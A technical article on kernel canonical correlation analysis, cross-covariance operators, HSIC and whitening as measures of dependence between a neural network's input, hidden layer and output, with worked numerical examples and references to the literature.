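# Kernel canonical correlation as a measure of the information passing through a neural network layer

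## Background: measuring dependence between an input, a hidden layer and an output

Kernel canonical correlation analysis (kernel CCA) is a statistical method for measuring how strongly two sets of variables depend on each other. From samples of both, it finds a function of the first set and a function of the second whose values correlate as highly as possible. It then finds another pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on until the pairs barely correlate. The functions can be nonlinear, so the method detects relationships that a straight line misses. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers developed it shortly after 2000 for ordinary data. *A Spectral Theory of Computation* (Renshaw-Whitman, 2026) applies it to a neural network, once between the input and a hidden layer and once between that layer and the output, to find out how much information about the input the layer retains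 and how much of that information is relevant to the output.

### A network cut at one layer

A feed-forward network applies its layers in order. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each entry of the result. Any hidden layer divides the network into two maps. The encoder ψ takes an input x to that layer's activations, and the decoder φ takes those activations to the output, so the network computes φ(ψ(x)). Amjad and Geiger (2018) start their analysis of information in networks from the same division in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*.

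A measure of statistical dependence needs random variables, but a trained network of this kind is deterministic, so the randomness has to come from the data. The input X is a random draw from the dataset, or from the distribution behind it, which makes the layer's activations H = ψ(X) and the output Y = φ(H) random variables too. The encoder side is the relation between X and H, and the decoder side is the relation between H and Y. Any measurement of either side depends on both the network and the data distribution, so running the same weights on a different set of images may change the dependence between X and H.

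Since Y is a function of H, the three variables form a chain X → H → Y, and X gives no further information about Y once H is known. This is the Markov condition, written X ⊥ Y | H. A skip connection can break it by copying earlier activations past a layer and adding them back later, so that part of what determines Y never passes through H. Renshaw-Whitman takes the condition to fail at every layer of a transformer, but that depends on the choice of H. The condition holds if H is the running sum to which every block adds its output, taken at all positions in the text, because the rest of the network computes from that sum alone. It can fail if H is only the output of a single block, since earlier activations can bypass that block.

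The condition also generally fails when Y is an example's true label instead of the network's output. H is still a function of X, but the label need not be a function of H. If the class depends on colour and the layer does not preserve information about colour, the input still helps predict the label even when every activation is known.

### Correlation and canonical correlation

The covariance of two numerical variables A and B is E[(A − E[A])(B − E[B])], where E denotes the average over the distribution. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. But X and H are vectors, often with thousands of entries each, and a relation that holds only between combinations of entries may not show up in the correlations between single entries.

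Harold Hotelling, a statistician and economic theorist, proposed canonical correlation analysis (CCA) for this problem in 1936. As Karakasis and Saad (2026) recount in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, one of his examples was a set of school tests: reading speed and reading power on one side, arithmetic speed and arithmetic power on the other. He reduced each side to a single weighted sum and chose the weights so that the two sums correlated as strongly as possible. With X and H in place of the school tests, and weight vectors u and v, the problem is to maximise

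Corr(uᵀX, vᵀH) = uᵀC_XH v / √(uᵀC_XX u · vᵀC_HH v).

Here C_XH is the matrix of covariances between entries of X and entries of H, while C_XX and C_HH hold the covariances within each side. Doubling u or v leaves the ratio unchanged, so one may fix both variances at 1 and maximise uᵀC_XH v alone. Setting the derivatives to zero then leads to an eigenvalue problem, provided that both within-side matrices have inverses:

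C_XX⁻¹ C_XH C_HH⁻¹ C_HX u = ρ² u.

The square root of the largest eigenvalue is the first canonical correlation. Each of the other eigenvectors gives a further pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. The total number of pairs equals the number of dimensions of the smaller side. Hotelling proved that all the canonical correlations lie between 0 and 1.

Canonical correlation can reveal a strong dependence that the correlations between individual entries barely show. Suppose that a signal s has variance 1, that two noise terms n and m each have variance 9, and that all three are independent. Let X = (s + n, n) and H = (s + m, m). The first entry of X and the first entry of H have correlation 0.1, and every other pair of entries, one from each side, has correlation zero. But the weights u = v = (1, −1) subtract the noise and leave s on both sides, so the first canonical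 correlation is 1. The second is 0, since n and m are independent. Because s accounts for only a tenth of the variance of the entries that contain it, the example also shows that a high canonical correlation does not mean the shared signal is large.

CCA still only considers weighted sums, so it can miss some of the dependence between an input and a hidden layer, which is by construction a nonlinear function of that input. Independent variables with finite variances are always uncorrelated, but uncorrelated variables can still be dependent, as Pérez-Rosero, Salazar-Dubois and colleagues (2025) note in *Notes on Kernel Methods*.

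### Mutual information, and why a deterministic layer makes it infinite

Mutual information is the textbook measure of dependence of any shape. For variables with a joint density p(x, h) it is

I(X;H) = ∫∫ p(x, h) log [ p(x, h) / ( p(x) p(h) ) ] dx dh.

The mutual information between the input X and the hidden layer H is the average log-ratio of their joint density to the density they would have if they were independent. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when X and H are independent.

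Mutual information is hard to estimate from samples because its formula uses a ratio of densities, and a sample gives little information about a density in many dimensions. With ten bins per coordinate, a histogram over a hundred coordinates has 10¹⁰⁰ cells, nearly all of them empty. The number of samples needed typically grows exponentially with dimension. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) reports that, for estimators that assume nothing about the distribution, the number also appears to grow exponentially with the mutual information, and that estimates level off when the true value is high. A theorem partly explains this. No distribution-free method can use N samples to establish, with high confidence, a lower bound on mutual information larger than the order of log N, so a thousand times more data raises the largest possible bound only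 by a constant.

Neural network estimators have not removed the difficulty. Some methods first apply invertible transformations to the data, but these do not lower its dimension, so the number of samples needed stays the same, as *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) points out.

For a network layer, the true mutual information between X and H is usually infinite, a worse problem that no estimator can solve. When H = ψ(X), all the pairs (x, h) lie on the graph of ψ, a surface with no volume, so the joint density in the formula does not exist. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) therefore uses the general definition. The range of each variable is divided into finitely many cells, and the mutual information between X and H is the supremum, over all such divisions, of the mutual information between the cell numbers.

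Suppose that X is uniform between 0 and 1 and that a layer with a single unit computes H = tanh(X). We can divide the range of X into n equal intervals and divide the range of H at the images of the same points. The interval containing X then determines the interval containing H, and vice versa. Each interval has probability 1/n, so the mutual information between the interval numbers is log n. Since n can be arbitrarily large, the supremum over partitions is infinite, and so is the mutual information between X and H.

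Amjad and Geiger prove the corresponding result for whole networks. They assume that the input distribution has a continuous component with a well-behaved density, and that the activation function either has a continuous, strictly positive derivative or is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it neither stretches nor shrinks distances by more than a fixed factor. Under these assumptions, I(X;H) is infinite for almost every choice of weights. Sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU activations qualify. The theorem does not cover the ordinary ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input. A step function restricts H to finitely many values, so the mutual information is finite. For the activations that qualify, I(X;H) stays infinite as training changes the weights, so it cannot be used to rank two layers or track one layer over time.

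Treating the finite dataset as the whole distribution only replaces the infinite value of I(X;H) with a finite constant. If the N inputs are all distinct and the layer maps no two of them to the same activations, then I(X;H) = log N. For 60,000 images, this is about 11 nats at every such layer, both before and after training.

On the decoder side, I(H;Y) is finite when Y is a class label, because it cannot exceed the label's entropy, which is 2.3 nats for ten equally common classes. When Y is the network's own continuous output, I(H;Y) is in general infinite, by the same argument as for tanh.

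Even where mutual information is finite, it stays the same under any invertible recoding of H. As Amjad and Geiger stress, it therefore cannot distinguish a layer that places the classes in tight, distant clusters from one that holds the same information in a scrambled form. The difference matters for a hidden layer because a simple decision rule would work on the clusters but fail on the scrambled form.

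One remedy is to add noise to the activations. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) prove that mutual information is finite in networks with continuous dropout, which multiplies each activation by a random factor. Their proof covers analytic activation functions such as tanh, and an earlier one covered ReLU. But the mutual information then depends on the amount of noise, which the analyst has to choose arbitrarily if the network itself runs without noise. For a single Gaussian unit of variance V with added Gaussian noise of variance s², the mutual information is ½ log(1 + V/s²), so when s is small, each halving of s adds about 0.69 nats.

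In a toy model by Adilova and colleagues, the information that a representation holds about the input beyond its class is low if the encoder packs each class tightly or if the noise is strong. Only the tight packing is a property of the encoder. Choices such as the noise strength also underlie a long dispute over whether layers compress their input during training.

### Kernels: functions at a price

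The alternative is to keep Hotelling's approach and replace the weighted sums with more general functions f(X) and g(H). Allowing every function of finite variance fails, because for any g we can choose f(x) = g(ψ(x)), which makes f(X) and g(H) equal for every input and their correlation 1. Renshaw-Whitman explains in operator terms that composing with ψ preserves the length of every function, so every singular value equals 1, whatever the layer computes. A useful measure needs functions flexible enough to follow a curve, with some penalty for following it too closely.

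A kernel is a symmetric function k(a, b) that scores the similarity of two data points and satisfies Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼ k(aᵢ, aⱼ) ≥ 0 for every finite set of points and every choice of coefficients c. This condition guarantees that some feature map Φ sends each data point to a vector, possibly with infinitely many coordinates, so that k(a, b) equals the inner product of Φ(a) and Φ(b). Evaluating k therefore gives inner products in the feature space without computing Φ. The linear kernel k(a, b) = aᵀb is the simplest case, with Φ(a) = a. The Gaussian kernel k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²) has an infinite-dimensional feature space. It equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ.

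Every kernel generates a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of the weighted sums f = Σᵢ αᵢ k(aᵢ, ·) and their limits. The inner product of k(a, ·) and k(b, ·) in this space is k(a, b), so evaluating a function at a point is the same as taking an inner product, f(a) = ⟨f, k(a, ·)⟩. This is the reproducing property that gives the space its name. Bach and Jordan (2002) conclude from this in *Kernel Independent Component Analysis* that finding the most correlated pair of functions in two RKHSs is equivalent to linear CCA on the feature vectors Φ(X) and Φ(H).

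With the linear kernel, the RKHS contains only the functions wᵀa, and kernel CCA reduces to Hotelling's method. With the Gaussian kernel, it contains smooth functions, and those that vary quickly have much larger norms. For example, if f must equal 1 at one point and −1 at another point a distance d away, its smallest possible squared norm is 2/(1 − exp(−d²/2σ²)), which is about 2.3 at d = 2σ and about 401 at d = 0.1σ. The calculation has to penalize large norms because Gaussian RKHS functions of large enough norm can approximate any function of finite variance. Without this penalty, the perfect correlations of the previous argument would occur again.

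The standard example of a dependence that kernel CCA detects and linear CCA misses is a parabola. Let X be a single number whose distribution is symmetric around zero, and let Y = X². X determines Y completely, yet Cov(X, Y) = E[X³] − E[X]E[X²] = 0, because E[X³] and E[X] are both zero by symmetry. Linear CCA, with one variable on each side, therefore gives a correlation of zero. Suppose we instead use a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 for X and keep the linear kernel for Y. The RKHS for X contains the function f(x) = exp(−x²/2), which is high where Y is small and low where Y is large. If X has a standard normal distribution, the correlation between f(X) and Y is −0.90. The function −f is in the same space and gives +0.90, and combinations of several such Gaussian functions with different centers come closer to 1.

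Bach and Jordan prove that, with a Gaussian kernel on the real line, the largest correlation is zero only if the two variables are independent. Polynomial kernels do not guarantee this, because their function spaces have finite dimension. The theorem applies to the full distribution, and working from a finite sample raises further difficulties.

On N samples, a kernel method works from the Gram matrix, the N by N matrix K with entries Kᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ). Bach and Jordan show that this matrix is enough, because any part of f that is orthogonal to the feature vectors of the samples contributes nothing to the values f(xᵢ). One can therefore restrict the search to weighted sums of the N functions k(xᵢ, ·), which are described by N coefficients. The Gram matrix for H is also N by N, whatever the width of the layer, so images with 3,072 pixel values and a layer with 512 units give matrices of equal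 size, with rows that refer to the same examples. A kernel that equals 1 for two examples of the same class and 0 otherwise gives a Gram matrix for the class labels Y.

Computing covariance involves subtracting the mean, and the kernel version subtracts the mean feature vector. Explicit subtraction is impossible in an infinite-dimensional space, but the Gram matrix of the centred features is PKP, where P = I − (1/N)11ᵀ, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. For the inputs 99, 100 and 101 under the linear kernel, the entries of K range from 9,801 to 10,201 and mostly reflect how far the data are from zero. After centring, the entries are −1, 0 and 1.

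The kernel CCA result depends on the choice of kernel and, for the Gaussian kernel, on σ. Bach and Jordan note that the space of functions shrinks as σ grows, so a larger σ can lower but not raise the highest correlation that the space allows. The definition of mutual information has no such setting, whereas an analyst using kernel CCA can vary the setting to see how the result changes.

### Origins of kernel CCA

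Several groups developed kernel canonical correlation within about two years. Karakasis and Saad credit Lai and Fyfe with the first published kernel version, in 2000, and Akaho with the formulation now in use, in 2001. Bach and Jordan derived the same two-variable algorithm. They acknowledge that Akaho and Melzer et al. had reached it independently, and describe Fyfe and Lai's version as similar but not identical.

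Bach and Jordan (2002) used kernel correlations for independent component analysis, which recovers independent source signals from recordings that mix them. The natural approach was to minimise the mutual information between the recovered signals, but mutual information is difficult to approximate from a finite sample. Kernel correlations are used on a network layer for much the same reason. Fukumizu, Bach and Gretton (2007) describe the purpose of kernel CCA more broadly, as extracting the information that two variables share, and list applications to genomic data, brain images and chaotic time series.

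Neural network researchers first used related tools, such as SVCCA (which uses linear canonical correlations) and CKA (a similarity score computed from Gram matrices), mainly to compare one set of activations with another. Charles Renshaw-Whitman's March 2026 draft, written in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, instead starts from a single layer. Renshaw-Whitman applies kernel CCA to the input X and the hidden layer H, and again to H and the output Y, then links the two sets of functions through a table called the routing matrix. Y can be the raw output or something computed from it, such as a toxicity score. The draft's worked examples are linear maps, finite-state machines and two small networks with hidden layers of 32 and 8 units. Renshaw-Whitman has not tested the method on a transformer language model and calls this the central open question.

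## The cross-covariance operator: dependence before whitening

Kernel CCA maximises a correlation, but it helps to study the covariance in its numerator first. For weighted sums of X and H with weights u and v, the matrix C_XH gives this covariance as uᵀC_XH v. The cross-covariance operator gives the covariance for any pair of functions, one from each RKHS.

### One operator for every pair of functions

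Choose a kernel k for the inputs and a kernel l for the activations. The cross-covariance operator C_XH is the linear map from the RKHS of l to the RKHS of k that satisfies

⟨f, C_XH g⟩ = Cov(f(X), g(H))

for every f in the RKHS of k and every g in the RKHS of l. According to *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016), Baker introduced such operators in 1970. The decoder side has its own operator, C_HY, with the same definition.

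The equation specifies the values the operator must produce, but we still have to show that such an operator exists. *Statistical Consistency of Kernel Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Fukumizu, Bach and Gretton, 2007) derives existence and uniqueness from Riesz's representation theorem, which requires the covariance to be bounded by a constant times ‖f‖‖g‖. This bound follows from the reproducing property. Since f(x) is the inner product of f with k(x, ·), |f(x)| is at most ‖f‖√k(x, x), so the standard deviation of f(X) is at most ‖f‖√E[k(X, X)]. The same argument applies to g, and a covariance never exceeds the product of the two standard deviations. For Gaussian kernels, k(x, x) = 1, so the covariance is at most ‖f‖‖g‖.

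The operator can also be written out as an average over the data:

C_XH = E[(Φ(X) − m_X) ⊗ (Ψ(H) − m_H)].

Here Φ and Ψ are the two feature maps, m_X and m_H are the mean feature vectors, and a ⊗ b is the operator that sends g to ⟨b, g⟩a. With linear kernels, the cross-covariance operator is the ordinary cross-covariance matrix.

A matrix always has a singular value decomposition, but an operator between infinite-dimensional spaces need not have one. Compactness is enough to guarantee it. Pick an orthonormal basis on each side, write the operator as an infinite table of numbers, and add up their squares. The square root of the total is the Hilbert-Schmidt norm. For a single term a ⊗ b it equals ‖a‖‖b‖, so for the average above it is at most √(E[k(X, X)] E[l(H, H)]), which is finite whenever both kernels are bounded. As Mollenhauer, Schuster and colleagues (2018), in *Singular Value Decomposition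 of Operators on Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, set out, every operator with a finite Hilbert-Schmidt norm is compact and therefore has a decomposition

C_XH = Σᵢ γᵢ fᵢ ⊗ gᵢ, with γ₁ ≥ γ₂ ≥ … > 0.

If there are infinitely many singular values γᵢ, they tend to zero. The γᵢ can differ from one layer to another, whereas the singular values over all functions of finite variance always equal 1.

Each singular function fᵢ assigns a score to every possible input, and each gᵢ assigns a score to every possible vector of activations. Over the dataset, the scores fᵢ(X) and gᵢ(H) have covariance γᵢ, while fᵢ(X) and gⱼ(H) have covariance zero when i and j differ. The first pair has the largest covariance of any two functions of norm 1, and each later pair has the largest covariance among such functions orthogonal to the earlier ones. Orthogonality here is in the RKHS inner product, so f₁(X) and f₂(X)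 may still be correlated, which CCA does not allow.

Gretton (2017), in *Representing and comparing probabilities*, plots several of these functions. In one example, two strongly dependent variables have a correlation of 0.00, and applying the first pair of singular functions to them raises it to 0.90. In another, the first two singular values are 0.11 and 0.06, while the correlations between the matching functions are 0.80 and 0.37. A small singular value can therefore accompany a strong relationship.

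### From samples to two Gram matrices

With N samples, an average over the pairs (xᵢ, hᵢ) replaces the expectation. Let K and L be the Gram matrices of the inputs and the activations, and let K̃ = PKP and L̃ = PLP be their centred versions. The best functions are weighted sums of the centred feature vectors of the samples, with coefficients α for f and β for g. The norms and the covariance then become

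‖f‖² = αᵀK̃α, ‖g‖² = βᵀL̃β, Cov(f, g) = (1/N) αᵀK̃L̃β.

Substituting a = K̃^½α and b = L̃^½β turns the two norms into ordinary vector lengths and the covariance into (1/N) aᵀK̃^½L̃^½b. The singular values of the sample operator are therefore those of the matrix (1/N) K̃^½L̃^½, and their squares are the eigenvalues of (1/N²) K̃L̃. At most N − 1 singular values are nonzero, because centring removes one dimension.

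The substitution is necessary because the coefficient matrix of the sample operator, in terms of the feature vectors, is P/N, and its N − 1 nonzero singular values all equal 1/N, whatever the data. Mollenhauer and colleagues explain the general problem, which is that the feature vectors are not orthonormal, so decomposing the coefficient matrix does not decompose the operator.

Two summaries of the spectrum are in common use. The constrained covariance (COCO) is the largest singular value. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, proposed, is the sum of the squares:

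COCO = γ₁ = (1/N) √λ_max(K̃L̃)

HSIC = Σᵢ γᵢ² = (1/N²) tr(K̃L̃)

λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. *Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence* (Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues, 2005) prints the COCO formula with the largest singular value of K̃L̃ instead, but its proof yields the eigenvalue. Code that uses the singular value can return a larger number, because K̃L̃ is usually not symmetric.

HSIC needs no decomposition. The trace equals the sum of K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ over all pairs of samples, so HSIC is large when inputs that are similar under k have activations that are similar under l. In *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) also interpret HSIC as the average squared covariance between a random function of X and a random function of H. These functions are drawn from Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions, with k and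 l as their covariances. COCO, by contrast, measures covariance only for the best pair of functions.

### Four inputs and a layer of two units

Suppose a hidden layer with two units receives four equally common inputs: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). One unit copies the first coordinate and the other outputs the product of the two coordinates. The activations are then (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), respectively. No two inputs share the same activations, so the layer loses no information.

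Use a Gaussian kernel for X and the linear kernel for H. Inputs that differ in one coordinate have squared distance 4 and kernel value a = exp(−2/σ²), and inputs that differ in both have kernel value a². The Gram matrices are

K = [1, a, a, a²; a, 1, a², a; a, a², 1, a; a², a, a, 1]

L = [2, 0, −2, 0; 0, 2, 0, −2; −2, 0, 2, 0; 0, −2, 0, 2]

with semicolons between rows. Every row of L sums to zero, so L̃ = L. Centring K subtracts the same number from every entry, which has no effect when K̃ multiplies a vector whose entries sum to zero.

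Two such vectors solve the problem. The vector s = (1, 1, −1, −1) lists the first unit's activations, and p = (1, −1, −1, 1) lists the second unit's. Multiplying out gives K̃s = (1 − a²)s, K̃p = (1 − a)²p, L̃s = 4s and L̃p = 4p. The nonzero eigenvalues of K̃L̃ are therefore 4(1 − a²) and 4(1 − a)². Dividing by N² = 16 and taking square roots gives

γ₁ = ½√(1 − a²) and γ₂ = ½(1 − a).

At σ = 1, a is about 0.135 and the singular values are 0.495 and 0.432. HSIC is the sum of their squares, 0.432, and the trace formula agrees: (8 − 8a)/16 = 0.432. (HSIC equals the second singular value only by an accident of these four points.)

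On the four inputs, f₁ takes the values ±0.495 and g₁ takes the values ±1, always with matching signs. Their correlation is therefore 1, as is that of the second pair. The second singular value is smaller only because a function of norm 1 in the Gaussian RKHS cannot vary as much with the agreement between signs as with the sign of one coordinate, which is a smoother function of the input.

The table repeats the calculation with other kernels and other scales for the activations. In every row the activations still determine the input exactly.

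| Kernel for X | Activations | First coordinate | Agreement of signs | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | as above | 0.495 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| Gaussian, σ = 2 | as above | 0.398 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| Linear | as above | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | both units doubled | 0.991 | 0.865 | 1.729 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | second unit doubled | 0.495 | 0.865 | 0.993 |

### When a zero operator means independence

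If X and H are independent, every function of X has zero covariance with every function of H, so the operator is zero. Whether a zero operator implies independence depends on the kernels. In the table's linear row, the agreement of signs has singular value 0, so if the layer consisted of the second unit alone, the whole operator would be zero even though the input determines the activation.

The converse holds when both kernels are characteristic. A kernel is characteristic if the mean feature vector E[Φ(X)] determines the distribution of X. The linear kernel is not characteristic, because its mean feature vector is the mean of X, which many distributions share. Ghoshal and Shao (2026), in *Resampling-free Inference for Time Series via RKHS Embedding*, list the Gaussian, Laplacian and inverse multiquadric kernels as characteristic. When both kernels are linear, a zero operator implies independence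 only in special cases, such as jointly Gaussian variables, which *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) mentions.

Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues proved an earlier version for universal kernels, whose RKHS can approximate any continuous function on a compact space arbitrarily closely. If X and H are dependent, some pair of bounded continuous functions has a nonzero covariance. Functions in the two RKHSs that are close enough to that pair also have a nonzero covariance, and dividing them by their norms gives functions of norm 1 whose covariance is still nonzero. Gretton (2015), in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test*, weakened the condition by using a result by Lyons to show that a characteristic kernel on each side is enough, even if the product of the two kernels is not characteristic on the pairs. *Characteristic and Universal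 Tensor Product Kernels* (2017) shows that this can fail with three or more variables, but the encoder side and the decoder side each involve only two.

For a deterministic layer, H = ψ(X) is independent of X only if the layer outputs the same activations for practically every input, so we don't need the theorem to establish dependence. On the encoder side, only the sizes of the singular values are of interest, and the theorem gives no lower bound on them. The functions that reveal the dependence in the proof may have very large norms, and dividing their covariance by those norms can leave a value close to zero.

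Gretton's 2017 tutorial illustrates this with samples from densities proportional to 1 + sin(ωx) sin(ωy). As ω rises from 1 to 4, the estimated COCO falls from 0.09 to 0.02. But the mutual information on a square of side 2π is about 0.14 nats for every positive integer ω, because a larger ω only repeats the same pattern in smaller copies. Independent uniform noise also gave a COCO of 0.02 in the tutorial, because the best pair of functions always has some accidental covariance in a finite sample. A permutation test measures this baseline by repeatedly shuffling which h goes with which x and recomputing COCO. More data lowers the baseline, but no sample size is enough for every distribution. Gretton, Smola and colleagues note in *Kernel Constrained Covariance for Dependence Measurement* that no test can distinguish dependent from independent variables in all circumstances.

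### What an unwhitened singular value mixes together

Each singular value is a covariance, so it factors into three parts:

γᵢ = Corr(fᵢ(X), gᵢ(H)) · sd(fᵢ(X)) · sd(gᵢ(H)),

where sd is the standard deviation over the data. Only the correlation measures how closely the two scores follow each other. The standard deviations depend on how widely the inputs and activations spread and on how much variation the kernels allow a function of norm 1.

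COCO favours functions with large variance, which may not be the most correlated ones, as Fukumizu, Bach and Gretton point out. In the earlier example, X = (s + n, n) and H = (s + m, m), where the shared signal s has variance 1 and the independent noise terms n and m each have variance 9. With linear kernels the operator is a matrix with a single nonzero entry, Cov(s + n, s + m) = 1. COCO is therefore 1, and the top singular functions are the first entries of X and H, which have a correlation of only 0.1. The weights (1, −1)/√2 recover s perfectly on both sides, giving a correlation of 1 but a covariance of only ½.

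The scale of the activations is often arbitrary too. In a ReLU network, doubling a hidden layer's weights and biases and halving its outgoing weights doubles every activation in the layer but leaves the network's outputs unchanged. With a linear kernel on H, every singular value on the encoder and decoder sides also doubles, and HSIC quadruples. Renshaw-Whitman's claim that unwhitened singular values can only decrease with depth therefore needs a condition on scale. Doubling a single unit's activations can also change the order of the modes, as the last row of the table shows.

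With a Gaussian kernel on H and a fixed bandwidth, doubling the activations has the same effect as halving σ. One common choice of σ, the median distance between samples, cancels a change in the scale of the whole layer but not a change in the scale of one unit. For continuous data, the singular values shrink towards zero when σ is very large or very small, because a very large σ makes every function of norm 1 nearly flat over the data and a very small σ lets such a function be large only near a few points.

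The choice of bandwidth can reverse a test's conclusion. In *Kernel Measures of Conditional Dependence*, Fukumizu, Gretton and colleagues generated uncorrelated pairs of variables and made them dependent by rotating their joint distribution through a small angle. They used HSIC to test 100 datasets of 200 points each. At 9 degrees, the test with the median bandwidth wrongly accepted independence 63 times. With a bandwidth chosen by matching the variance of HSIC to its theoretical value, it made this mistake once. At zero degrees, where the variables are independent, both versions accepted independence 93 times, so the second bandwidth detected dependence more often without raising more false alarms.

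Normalising HSIC, as CKA does, removes the effect of doubling all of a layer's activations, but not the effect of doubling a single unit's activations. With linear kernels, whitening removes both effects.

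## Whitening: from covariances to canonical correlations

An unwhitened singular value is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Kernel CCA removes the standard deviations by requiring the functions' scores to have variance 1 over the data, instead of requiring the functions to have norm 1. This creates a serious problem on the encoder side of a network, where a deterministic layer and a flexible enough kernel make every canonical correlation equal to 1.

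### The whitened operator

The covariance operator C_XX is the cross-covariance operator of X with itself, so ⟨f, C_XX f⟩ = Var(f(X)). The operator C_HH gives the variance of g(H) in the same way. Kernel CCA therefore solves the problem

maximise ⟨f, C_XH g⟩ subject to ⟨f, C_XX f⟩ = 1 and ⟨g, C_HH g⟩ = 1.

Suppose for now that both covariance operators have inverses, and let a = C_XX^½ f and b = C_HH^½ g. Then ‖a‖² = ⟨f, C_XX f⟩, so the constraints reduce to ‖a‖ = ‖b‖ = 1. Substituting f = C_XX^−½ a and g = C_HH^−½ b turns the covariance into ⟨a, V_XH b⟩, where

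V_XH = C_XX^−½ C_XH C_HH^−½.

This is the whitened cross-covariance operator. Its singular values, in decreasing order, are the canonical correlations. Since ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ = Cov(fᵢ(X), fⱼ(X)), orthogonal singular vectors now correspond to uncorrelated scores, as Hotelling's method requires.

The example of a weak signal in strong noise shows the effect. There X = (s + n, n) and H = (s + m, m), with variance 1 for s and 9 for n and m. With linear kernels,

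C_XX = C_HH = [10, 9; 9, 9] and C_XH = [1, 0; 0, 0].

C_XH has a single nonzero entry, so V_XH has a single nonzero singular value. This value equals the top-left entry of C_XX⁻¹ = [1, −1; −1, 10/9], so the first canonical correlation is 1. The first column of C_XX⁻¹ gives the weights (1, −1) that cancel the noise.

Rescaling the units doesn't change the canonical correlations when the kernel on H is linear. Replacing H by DH, for any invertible matrix D, multiplies V_XH by an orthogonal matrix, which leaves its singular values unchanged. For the layer with four inputs and two units, the canonical correlations are 1 and 1 in every row of the table that uses a Gaussian kernel for X, whatever the bandwidth or the scale of the units. They are 1 and 0 in the row that uses a linear kernel for X, because the agreement of the two signs is uncorrelated with both input coordinates.

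Whitening can also make a dependence easier to detect. In the rotation experiment of *Kernel Measures of Conditional Dependence*, Fukumizu and colleagues compared HSIC with its whitened counterpart, the sum of the squared canonical correlations. At a rotation of 4.5 degrees, HSIC with the median bandwidth wrongly accepted independence for 92 of 100 datasets. The whitened measure with the same bandwidth made this mistake for 15 to 23 datasets, depending on the value of its small regularisation parameter, and a nearest-neighbour estimate of mutual information made it for 43 to 62. When the variables were independent, the whitened measure and HSIC accepted independence about equally often, so the gain did not come from extra false alarms.

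### Baker's factorisation

The derivation above relies on inverses that usually do not exist. In an infinite-dimensional RKHS the eigenvalues of C_XX tend to zero, so C_XX^−½ stretches some functions by arbitrarily large factors and has no value at all for others. Baker (1973), in *Joint measures and cross-covariance operators*, avoided the problem by factorising the cross-covariance operator instead of dividing it:

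C_XH = C_XX^½ V_XH C_HH^½.

Exactly one bounded operator V_XH satisfies this equation and ignores functions that are constant over the data. Its norm is at most 1.

The operator exists because a covariance never exceeds the product of the standard deviations:

|Cov(f(X), g(H))| ≤ sd(f(X)) · sd(g(H)) = ‖C_XX^½ f‖ ‖C_HH^½ g‖.

If two functions have the same image under C_XX^½, their difference has zero variance, so both have the same covariance with every g(H). The covariance therefore depends only on a = C_XX^½ f and b = C_HH^½ g, and its size is at most ‖a‖‖b‖. Riesz's theorem, which also gave C_XH, gives an operator V_XH that produces these covariances. By the same bound, no canonical correlation exceeds 1. In their 2007 consistency paper, Fukumizu and colleagues keep the formula with inverse square roots as shorthand, acknowledging that it abuses notation.

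C_XH is compact whenever both kernels are bounded, but V_XH may not be. If H = X, for example, V_XH is the identity, apart from constant functions, and every unit vector is a top singular vector. Fukumizu and colleagues give a sufficient condition for compactness, which is that the mean square contingency

∫∫ [ p(x, h) / (p(x) p(h)) − 1 ]² p(x) p(h) dx dh

be finite. A deterministic layer with continuous activations cannot meet this condition, since X and H then have no joint density. The same paper proves that the functions estimated by kernel CCA approach the true ones as the sample grows, but the proof assumes that V_XH is compact. It therefore gives no guarantee for the encoder side of such a layer when the kernels are Gaussian.

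### Maximal correlation

The norm of V_XH is the highest correlation that functions in the two RKHSs can reach or approach. Allowing all functions with finite, positive variance gives the maximal correlation, named after Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi. In *On Measures of Dependence*, Rényi (1959) proposed seven postulates for a measure of dependence between two real variables and showed that the maximal correlation satisfies them all. Among other things, the postulates require the measure to be 0 exactly when the variables are independent, to be 1 whenever either variable is a function of the other, and to stay the same under one-to-one transformations of the variables.

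Kernel CCA gives the maximal correlation if both kernels are rich enough. *Kernel Measures of Conditional Dependence* defines this condition as the ability of sums of RKHS functions and constants to approximate every function of finite variance with arbitrarily small mean squared error over the data. Gaussian and Laplacian kernels meet the condition for every distribution on a Euclidean space. When it holds, any two such functions f and g have RKHS approximations with nearly the same correlation, so restricting f and g to the RKHSs does not lower the supremum.

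The rest of the spectrum is also independent of the kernel. For any f and g,

Cov(f(X), g(H)) = Cov(f(X), E[g(H) | X]),

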